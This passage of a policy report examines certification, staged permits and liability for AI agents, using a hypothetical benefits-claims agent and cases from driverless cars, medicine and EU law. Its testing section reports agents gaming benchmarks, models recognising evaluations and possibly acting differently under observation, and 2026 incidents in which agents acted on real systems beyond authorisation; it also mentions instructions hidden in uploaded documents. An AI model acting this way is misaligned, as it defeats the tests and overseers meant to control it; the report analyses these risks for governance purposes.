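ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is the best-known certifiable standard for AI. It covers an organisation's management system, so auditors check whether the organisation has an AI policy, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and effects on people, and corrects problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation may leave some out if it justifies doing so. Certificates usually last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

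An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor may read a test report without running the agent. The company behind the benefits agent could hold a certificate even if the agent misread the rule on student income, provided the company recorded the errors and followed them up. The certificate is still useful to a buyer, because a supplier with no process for handling errors is a greater risk, but the buyer cannot use it to decide how much autonomy the agent should have.

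AIUC-1 comes closer to testing an agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, launched it in 2025 specifically for agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Besides reviewing policies and controls, testers attack the agent with hostile prompts to see whether it leaks data, invents facts or calls tools without authorisation. A certificate lasts a year, with further technical tests at least every quarter.

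AIUC-1's quarterly testing suits a product that changes often. But an agent can resist every attack and still apply the household rules wrongly, and the standard does not determine how much human involvement the agent needs. The company that wrote the standard also has a commercial interest in insuring certified agents.

### Driverless cars in California

California has issued staged permits for much longer. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

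Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received its driverless testing permit in October 2020 and its deployment permit in September 2021. In June 2022 the commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco, but only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour, and not in heavy rain or fog. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted three to one to allow paid rides throughout the city at any hour.

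Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 by night. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, calling the cars unsafe for public operation. It also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information by at first showing it video of the collision but not of the dragging. Cruise disputed this. But in November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business the following month.

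The staged system let the DMV shrink Cruise's fleet without closing the service, and suspend its driverless permits while still allowing it to test with safety drivers. But the suspension came only 75 days after the commission had greatly expanded Cruise's permission to operate, so a record that satisfied regulators at one stage did not reliably predict performance at the next. The DMV also depended on Cruise for evidence about the company's own failure.

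Waymo kept its permits throughout. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, compared 56.7 million driverless miles in four cities, two of them in California, with a benchmark for human drivers. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. This suggests that the permits did not prevent a good system from expanding, though it does not prove that they made the cars safer.

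### Britain's driving test for machines

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns more of the responsibility through the authorisation. Reed and colleagues describe its assessment as effectively a driving test for the vehicle. Ministers authorise a vehicle for stated places and circumstances, and specify whether a person must be ready to take over. A named company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

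The Act also makes it a criminal offence to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. This addresses the main problem in the Cruise case. But the government plans to implement the Act fully only in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet to judge it by.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals is closer to office work. The state's AI office can relax rules for a limited experiment, and in January 2026 it announced one with Doctronic, a health technology company. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions. The trial excludes opioids and drugs for attention deficit disorder, among others. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before they take effect. After that, the system can renew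 medicines in that class without a doctor's approval, which moves it from level 4 to roughly level 5 for that class.

Doctronic reported beforehand that its system's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That is encouraging, but planning urgent-care treatment is a different task from renewing a prescription.

If 250 renewals are reviewed and none contains an error, the state can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. This is because, if each renewal has an independent probability p of containing an error, the probability that n renewals are all correct is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n ≈ 3/p. An error rate of 1.2% might be acceptable for a mild allergy medicine but not for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. Kalra and Paddock (2016) made a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. A fleet would have to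 drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as American drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

A benefits agency would collect cases faster than a car company collects data on deaths. To show that the agent makes a given type of serious error in fewer than one claim in 10,000, the agency would need 30,000 claims without that error. At 2,000 claims a day, it would process that many in 15 working days. But someone would have to check them, which would take 7,500 hours at 15 minutes per claim.

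### Changes approved in advance

American medical-device law offers one way to keep a certificate from lapsing with every update. Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to include a predetermined change control plan in their applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the intended changes, how each will be tested and what counts as a pass, and how the changes affect benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

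Similarly, the AI Act's rule on substantial modifications exempts changes to high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider specified those changes in advance.

For the benefits agent, a plan might allow the supplier to install a newer version of the same model if the agent again decides enough hidden claims correctly and halts at every checkpoint. The plan could also allow shorter prompts or a clearer letter template, but not a new payment tool. The FDA expects planned changes to be specific and testable, which works well for changes such as extending tumour-detection software to another brand of scanner. A new general-purpose model is harder to plan for, because it may behave differently in ways nobody thought to list.

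### What carries over to general agents

Several features of these permits would work for agents. A regulator can expand permission one type of action at a time, as Utah does with medicines, and return a system to an earlier stage after a failure, as California did. It can also approve routine changes in advance and punish a company that hides evidence.

The measure of success is harder to transfer. The police, the passengers and usually the press notice a car crash. A claimant whom the agent wrongly refuses may give up, and then nobody records an error. An agency would have to look for such cases, for example by reopening a random sample of rejections.

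The bigger difference is the range of tasks. California could restrict Cruise to certain streets, hours and weather because those conditions describe most of what makes driving difficult. Reed and colleagues warn that rules for testing vehicles are too specific to driving to generalise easily. The benefits agent is an intermediate case, because the law defines entitlement and the agency has years of old claims to test on. Certifying it to decide one type of claim seems feasible. It is hard to see how anyone could test an agent for "office work" in general, since that includes booking travel, negotiating with suppliers and writing software, which can each fail in different ways.

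### Agents that change and tasks that resist sampling

The formula n ≈ 3/p assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. A new rule on student income or a recession that brought in many self-employed claimants would break this assumption. So would a fraudster who hides instructions to the agent in an uploaded pay slip, because he will keep trying until something works, and his claims are not random draws from the same pool as last year's.

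The certificate that Feng and colleagues propose would also remain valid even if the agent's behaviour drifted as it accumulated notes from earlier cases, because the agent's specifications would not have changed. This is fairly easy to fix by adding an expiry date and suspending the certificate if errors in a monthly sample exceed a limit.

For open-ended tasks, the most promising approach is to certify limits that hold whatever the agent tries. If the payment system blocks any sum above $2,000 without a signature, a certifier needs to examine only that system and the credentials, and doesn't have to predict every way the agent might attempt a larger payment. This works for certifying the agent's scope of action and fixed checkpoints, but not the quality of its decisions.

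### Can a test show how an agent will behave in use?

An agent can do well on a test without being good at the job. Lassiter and Bent note that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores, and that evaluations seldom detect or penalise this. For example, if the benefits agent can find the original decisions in the case record, it can score highly without applying the rules. Keeping the test cases secret from developers helps. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a NIST programme, begun in July 2026, that evaluates models on data withheld from developers.

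Secret test cases do not help if a model can recognise that it is in a test. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from evaluations and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently, but a certifier would have to rule out that possibility, since an agent that stops for approval only during tests would be wrongly certified.

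In 2026 several agents made the opposite mistake and acted on real systems during tests. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, and more than 80 in his own tally. He is an executive at a security vendor, which stands to gain from a high count, but the companies' own disclosures are serious. In some, agents entered outside organisations' computers during security evaluations. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

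These incidents imply that a certifier needs secure facilities before it starts testing. Telling an agent that it is in a simulation does not contain it and may make it more reckless. The incidents also make test results harder to interpret, because an agent that behaves badly when it believes nothing is real might behave better in real work, or might mistake real work for a test and behave badly there too.

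In October the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice on such tests. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends restricting network access to an approved list where possible, using computing infrastructure only once, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit weak points. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices also include independent external auditors and a structured risk assessment before an evaluation starts.

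NIST, NSA and CISA also define a "control incident", in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits, and a "near-miss", an event that could foreseeably have become one. Both would be good grounds for suspending a certificate. If the benefits agent found a way to pay a claim without the required signature, that would be a control incident even if the claimant was entitled to the money. But the definition excludes actions that an attacker induced, so a certificate would need a separate rule for attacks like the fraudster's pay slip.

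The best answer to doubts about testing is to test the agent in real conditions before giving it any power. The agency could run the agent on live claims for several weeks while caseworkers decided the same claims without seeing its output. Using live claims would give the agent fewer clues that it was being tested, and it could not pay or reject anyone. The trial would not show the effects of the agent's own actions, such as how claimants respond to its letters. The agency could then study these effects under a staged permit that at first allowed the agent only to send letters and make small payments.

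### Who pays the certifier?

Companies usually pay their certifiers, and often care more about having a certificate than about what it proves. A strict certifier may therefore lose customers to a lenient one. The independent audits that Illinois will require of frontier developers from 2028 could create the same conflict of interest if developers choose and pay their auditors.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their environmental auditors. The auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true share was 59%. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. Later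 they paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

The same arrangement could work for agents. Suppliers would pay into a fund, a public body would assign the certifier, and a second certifier would repeat a share of the tests. Measuring smoke is easier than judging whether a caseworker's approval is meaningful, so two honest certifiers might disagree more often about an agent than about a chimney's emissions. The fund would also have to pay enough to attract people who could work for AI companies instead. The buyer can't be relied on to demand a strict certifier, because an agency with a backlog of claims also benefits from a certificate that lets its agent do more alone.

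## Who is liable when an agent causes harm, and does liability limit autonomy?

Before an agent starts work, a certificate limits what it may do. Liability lets the owner choose any level of autonomy but makes somebody pay if the agent causes harm. With liability alone, a benefits agency will therefore avoid level 5 autonomy only if it expects the agent's mistakes to cost it more than it saves on caseworkers.

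In the earlier example, caseworkers spent 100 hours a day reviewing 400 rejections and caught nine of the 12 wrong ones. At $40 an hour, that costs $4,000 a day, or about $440 for each wrongful rejection prevented. Suppose a wrongful rejection costs the claimant $3,000 in late fees, debts and moving costs. The review clearly benefits society more than it costs, but it saves the agency money only if the agency would otherwise have to compensate at least 15% of these claimants. If fewer of them sue and win, level 5 is cheaper for the agency. The official who chooses the level rarely pays either way, since compensation comes out of a public budget.

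### Negligence, defective products and responsibility for an agent

Under the law of negligence, people who fail to take reasonable care are liable for the harm that results. An agency might be negligent if it kept its agent at level 5 after a monthly sample showed the agent misreading the rule on student income. Without that sample, negligence would be harder to prove, because liability depends on which risks a careful person would have foreseen. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system can be explained. An owner may therefore have a better defence for a bizarre failure than for a familiar one.

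Negligence law also gives an agency a reason to keep requiring a caseworker's signature, even if she hardly reads what she signs, because the signature makes the agency appear to have taken care. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. Suppose an agent reorders a patient's medicine at ten times the right dose and she ends up in hospital. She would have to prove that the product was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone at the software company was careless.

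The law of agency makes a principal responsible for what an agent does on the principal's behalf. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, distinguishes actual authority, which the principal grants, from apparent authority, which arises when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe the agent has authority. A shop that forbids its sales assistant to give refunds above $100 may still have to honour a $150 refund if customers had no way to know about the limit.

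An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense, because agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. A human agent owes duties to the principal and can be sued. Software cannot consent, own money or appear in court. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

Courts can reach much the same result without calling the software an agent. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Under the American E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A United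 Nations model law on automated contracting, which Reed and colleagues discuss, makes the user responsible unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way.

The analogy matters most when an agent exceeds its permissions. An employer is generally not liable for what an employee does outside the scope of the job, so a company that could treat its software as an employee might argue that the software acted outside its role. If the software is an instrument, the company has to explain why it did not control it.

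A user's permission may not make an agent's actions lawful. Baker McKenzie describes a suit by an online marketplace against the developer of an AI browser agent that entered customers' password-protected accounts. A court provisionally banned the agent from doing so, rejecting the argument that an agent necessarily has its user's right of access. The ban is on hold during an appeal.

### California's AB 316

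Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The bill passed its final Assembly vote by 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), although the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the technology industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce as opponents.

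The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". AB 316 creates no new claim, so a plaintiff still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground. Defendants keep every other defence. They can still argue, for example, that their conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. If the benefits agency switched off an approval checkpoint, the supplier could say so and ask the court to reduce its share of the liability.

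AB 316 bars a company from arguing that its agent acted by itself, but the company can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. For a very autonomous agent, these are nearly the same argument. The success of the foreseeability defence will depend largely on how specifically courts describe the risk, which AB 316 does not settle. It may be unforeseeable that an agent would send a third reminder letter and then close a claim, but it is easy to foresee that an unattended agent will sometimes close claims wrongly. If courts accept the general description, greater autonomy will weaken the defence.

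### The new European directive

The European Union has gone further with Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. In the text that Lexaris reproduces, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. The developer of a defective component, which could be the underlying model, can also be liable. Free and open-source software is outside the rules if nobody supplies it commercially.

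A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The most important passage for agents is a recital stating that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the resulting harm. Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, and manufacturers must allow for foreseeable lapses of concentration by users. A supplier whose agent depends on an alert human approver could therefore find it hard to blame harm on the approver's tiredness. A manufacturer that can still send updates generally can't avoid liability by showing that a software fault arose after the sale.

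The patient who received the wrong dose cannot tell whether the model, the pharmacy's tool or the instructions caused the error. Under the directive, once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs, in a form she can understand. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. If it complies but the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company has to rebut that presumption.

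The court also presumes a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The AI Act's high-risk duties would probably count, but they have been postponed to December 2027, so most claimants cannot use them yet.

Agent developers may find it particularly useful that a manufacturer has a defence if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may depart from this defence. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, found that Finland's draft left it out while nine other countries were keeping it.

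The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable. A buyer who only uses an agent remains subject to ordinary negligence law, even though the buyer often sets the agent's level of autonomy. A supplier worried about the directive might build in a checkpoint that customers cannot switch off. A buyer who then substantially modifies the agent and puts it into service takes on the manufacturer's liability.

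### How many countries are ready

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and by early December at least four of the 27 had done so. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania in late summer, and A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished in November, but this count includes Lithuania because Reed Smith gives the date and number of its act. The total may be higher, since Dutch and Slovak bills were also close to adoption.

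Many other member states will transpose the directive late. On 4 December, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, and Ireland had not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so for now an Austrian patient would have to sue a software company under the old law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

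Britain is not bound by the directive, though its Law Commission proposed a similar change on 8 October. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) expects the commission's final report in late 2027.

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which was the more relevant of the two directives for a benefits agent. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it foresaw no agreement.

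### Who pays for 500 wrong rejections?

Suppose the benefits agent misreads the rule on student income and wrongly rejects 500 students. Their first remedy is an appeal, which gets them the benefit they were owed but usually doesn't cover the cost of an eviction while they waited.

To get compensation, students would have to sue the agency. In the EU, the GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage from a breach, so a student could claim if the agency had no legal basis for making the decision without a person. In the United States, public bodies are often immune from claims for damages unless a statute allows them. Such suits can succeed, but they can be slow. Between 2013 and 2015, software at Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state's supreme court ruled in 2022 that victims could seek damages, and the state settled for $20 million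 that year.

The students would have little chance against the software company. The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. It excludes pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from such harm, such as a refused benefit. A student with medically recognised psychological harm might have a claim, but she would have to argue that the agent was unsafe, not merely wrong. Under negligence law, courts are also generally reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial loss. AB 316 would stop the company from blaming the agent's autonomy but would not give the students a claim.

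The agency can sue the supplier under their contract. Suppose the supplier was in breach, and the agency has paid the students $1.5 million and spent another $100,000 reopening their cases. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees, here $600,000. An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, can shift the cost to either party.

| Contract term | Supplier pays | Agency pays |
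|---|---|---|
| Cap of one year's fees | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Supplier indemnifies the agency without a cap | $1,600,000 | Nothing |
| Agency indemnifies the supplier for claims from its use of the agent | Nothing | $1,600,000 |

The cap leaves most of the loss with the agency, which is sensible if the agency chose to run the agent unattended but less so if the supplier concealed a known fault. A supplier that gave an uncapped indemnity would probably insist that the agency keep the checkpoint switched on, and the contract would then limit autonomy more directly than the courts do. The supplier might try to recover its loss from the model's developer, but the developer's liability might also be capped.

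These terms bind only the companies and agencies that sign them. Under the directive, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. American federal agencies generally cannot promise an open-ended indemnity, because it would commit money that Congress has not approved.

### What insurers do in 2026

Insurance could turn the remote risk of a lawsuit into a yearly premium that depends on how the agent operates. In 2026, however, many insurers have preferred to avoid AI risks. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy forms for the industry, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes one that removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies when generative AI is involved.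 The form defines generative AI as any trained model that can create "content or responses", which would include the model inside most agents.

The lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that by July, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Some insurers go further with what Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* calls absolute exclusions, which can apply to any product that incorporates AI and anything a virtual agent tells a customer.

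The standard exclusions would hardly affect the 500 students, since general liability insurance mostly did not cover wrongly refused benefits anyway. The supplier would rely on its technology errors-and-omissions policy, which covers clients' losses from faulty software. Jones Day (2026) notes that these policies and cyber policies may still cover some AI losses. An absolute exclusion could remove that cover too.

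Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI and tie it to tests or controls. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Since 2025, Armilla, a Canadian start-up, has offered cover through Lloyd's of London that can pay out if a system performs worse than when it was first assessed. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its insurance to its own certificate for agents.

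A rough calculation suggests that such cover, if priced according to risk, would favour sampling and spending limits over human approval of each decision. If an agency has a one-in-twenty chance each year of an error like the one that cost $1.6 million, insurance against it must cost at least $80,000 a year. A control that halved the risk would justify a discount of about $40,000. That would pay for checking 40 rejections a week, which costs about $20,000 a year and might well reveal a misread rule early, but not for reviewing every rejection, which costs around $1 million a year.

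### When victims cannot prove their case or collect

An agent's error can pass through a model, a harness, several tools and a customer's settings, and each company involved can blame another. The directive partly addresses this by letting the victim claim the full amount from any liable manufacturer, with the liable manufacturers then dividing the compensation among themselves. German courts can also order suppliers outside the lawsuit to disclose evidence, but according to A&O Shearman, their refusal does not create a presumption of defect. These rules don't help the victim if nobody recorded what the agent did, or if the loss is purely financial.

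Some lawyers and economists would extend strict liability to whoever operates the agent. This would end disputes over whether the harm was foreseeable and put the cost on the party that sets the agent's level of autonomy. The main objection is that caseworkers make mistakes too, and an agency that pays for every error by its agent but for few errors by its staff may keep using staff even when the agent is more accurate. A fair rule would have to make the agency pay for wrongful rejections whether the agent or a caseworker made them.

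Strict liability achieves little if the defendant cannot pay. A start-up with $200,000 in the bank loses no more from a $50 million judgment than from one for $200,000, so it has little reason to prevent the larger harm. Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). The usual remedy is compulsory insurance, as for cars, but it encourages care only if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. To judge this for AI agents, they would need logs, test results and notice of changes to the settings. The *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024) does not require insurance, but a recital lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies.

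Some possible harms exceed what any company or insurer could pay. American nuclear law addresses a similar problem by requiring reactor operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a large accident, in return for a cap on their liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil instead proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been catastrophic, so that developers pay for the risk before a catastrophe happens. His proposal depends on courts estimating how close a minor incident came to disaster, which would be hard.

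Small, widespread harms raise the opposite difficulty, because a student who loses $300 will rarely hire a lawyer and may assume the rejection was correct. Collective lawsuits help once somebody notices the pattern, as in Michigan. A legislature could also require the agency to reopen every similar case whenever one claimant wins, so that a single successful appeal would lead to 500 corrected decisions.

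## Have the rules changed how much autonomy deployed agents have?

A rule changes an agent's autonomy only if somebody builds, sells or configures the agent differently because of it. For the benefits agency, that could mean moving rejections from level 5 to level 4, adding a checkpoint or a log, delaying the purchase by a year, or not buying the agent at all. A rule can also raise autonomy, for example if a statute permits fully automated decisions and the agency then stops asking caseworkers to sign them.

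Changes like these are easier to find than their causes. If the agency starts requiring a signature on every rejection in the month a new rule takes effect, it may be responding to the rule, or to a security incident or a newspaper story about an evicted claimant. Suppliers also add controls because customers want them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked software developers about granting coding agents more autonomy, and in 59% of the responses they wanted agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. One developer wanted to decide what the agent could access, change and delete "without having to supervise every action". A company with such customers would probably build permission settings even if no law required them.

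The best evidence would compare the same agent where a rule applies and where it does not, or before and after the rule took effect, but such comparisons are rare.

### Longer runs and fewer approvals

The most detailed study of deployed agents' autonomy is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). For each prompt, Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

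More experienced users also required manual approval less often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. The default settings may explain part of this difference, because at the time new users had to approve each action until they changed those settings.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring and argues that rules should not require a person to approve every action, though it sells the product that such a rule would slow down. The interruptions are weak evidence of safety, because the most common reason was to supply missing context or corrections (32%), and the next was that Claude was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). An agency also can't interrupt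 a payment that the agent has already made.

To look beyond coding, Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, which is an upper limit because Claude sometimes misclassified calls as having human involvement. Involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%). It may therefore be a mistake to base an oversight rule on the assumption that people watch difficult work more closely, though complex tasks are not always risky.

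A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, which include what counts as finished, and 20% of those about how to do it. This roughly fits Reed and colleagues' division between goal autonomy and solution autonomy, except that the agent made the other 30% of the decisions about what to do.

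Data from outside Anthropic point the same way. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions shared voluntarily by open-source developers. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted almost an hour. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Users were still paying attention, and they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported failures in nearly half of all turns. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, so the study is independent of Anthropic but largely covers the same product.

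*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%, with most of the increase in the first half of 2026. A model estimated how long the tasks would take, and most of the researchers work for OpenAI. The figure measures how much work people delegate, not how often they approve the agent's steps.

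The clearest change in approvals came from a developer's own decision. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, replacing a person's approval of each action. The agent returns to manual approval only if the check blocks it three times in a row or 20 times in a session. Anthropic cited safety and longer uninterrupted work as its reasons and did not mention any law in its announcement. Users were already starting a quarter of interactive sessions with permission prompts switched off. Large business customers kept the old default for longer so that their administrators could review the new one.

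Most of the data concern software development, where hardly any of the rules described so far limit autonomy. The data therefore show how much autonomy agents get when developers and users are free to choose, not that the rules have failed. Finding the effect of a rule on automated benefit decisions would require the same measurements from benefits offices.

### What developers disclose voluntarily

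The latest AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It has eight entries per agent on safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of the 240 entries are empty because there was no public information. Only four agents had a safety report that covered the agent itself, not just the underlying model. For 23 agents, there was no information on third-party testing.

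The record on stopping an agent is better. Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, but Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n do not, even though they run unattended. Some business platforms only let a customer stop all agents at once, so a benefits agency using one would have to halt every claim its agents were handling to stop one bad payment.

Staufer and colleagues read public documents but did not test the agents, so some of the controls they could not find may exist. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. They conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient, which seems right, at least for buyers who must choose an agent from published information. Developers do publish what customers ask for. Only five agents lacked any documented compliance standard, such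 as a security certificate, while ten had no published AI safety framework.

The index also suggests that law has not determined how much autonomy consumer agents have. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout, while Perplexity's Comet browser runs on its own once started. Both companies are American and subject to much the same law, so the difference is more likely a product decision.

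The next edition could provide a before-and-after test of the AI Act's disclosure rule, which since August 2026 has required agents that deal with the public to tell people they are dealing with AI. At the end of 2025, 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of doing this by default. If that number falls sharply, and falls most among agents sold in Europe, the law will be a good explanation.

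### Siri AI on European iPhones

The clearest case of a withheld agent is Siri AI, the new version of Apple's assistant, which can carry out tasks in other apps. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that it would not release Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. It blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms.

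Apple says the DMA would require it to give rival assistants the same access as Siri AI, and that they could then read messages, make purchases and control other apps without the user's continuing oversight. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, which would give rivals the same features more safely, and wanted 18 months to introduce it. It says the European Commission rejected this and every other proposal.

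The Commission disputes that account. Its spokesman Ricardo Cardoso said that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from launching new products in the EU, and that Apple had not developed a compliant solution, according to InfoCom's *Νέα αντιπαράθεση Apple και ΕΕ για το Siri AI και τον DMA* (2026). Apple also has an interest in blaming the DMA, since it had called for the law's repeal the previous September (Fortune, 2025).

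The DMA's access rules cover the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not the Mac's, and Europeans have been able to use Siri AI on a Mac since September. According to *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*, it was still missing from European iPhones and iPads in November, with talks continuing and no launch date. A general worry about European privacy or AI law would presumably have kept it off the Mac too. The DMA is therefore very probably why Apple withheld it from iPhones and iPads, although the comparison with the Mac cannot show whether Apple had to do so or preferred that to opening its system to rivals.

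The case is a poor example of a rule limiting autonomy, because the DMA does not limit what an agent may do on its own, and complying with it would have let Apple's competitors do more. The practical loss also varies by country. Siri AI does not support German, so many people in Germany would have had little use for it anyway.

Apple also withheld Siri AI in China, where it said it had to work "through regulatory requirements", according to Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*. Apple's statement is too vague to connect the delay to any rule on agents. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 without the European Economic Area and Switzerland, saying only that it was still working on access there, and the agent became available there later. A company might delay a launch like this to finish its legal checks or to limit demand at first.

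### Chinese offices and banks

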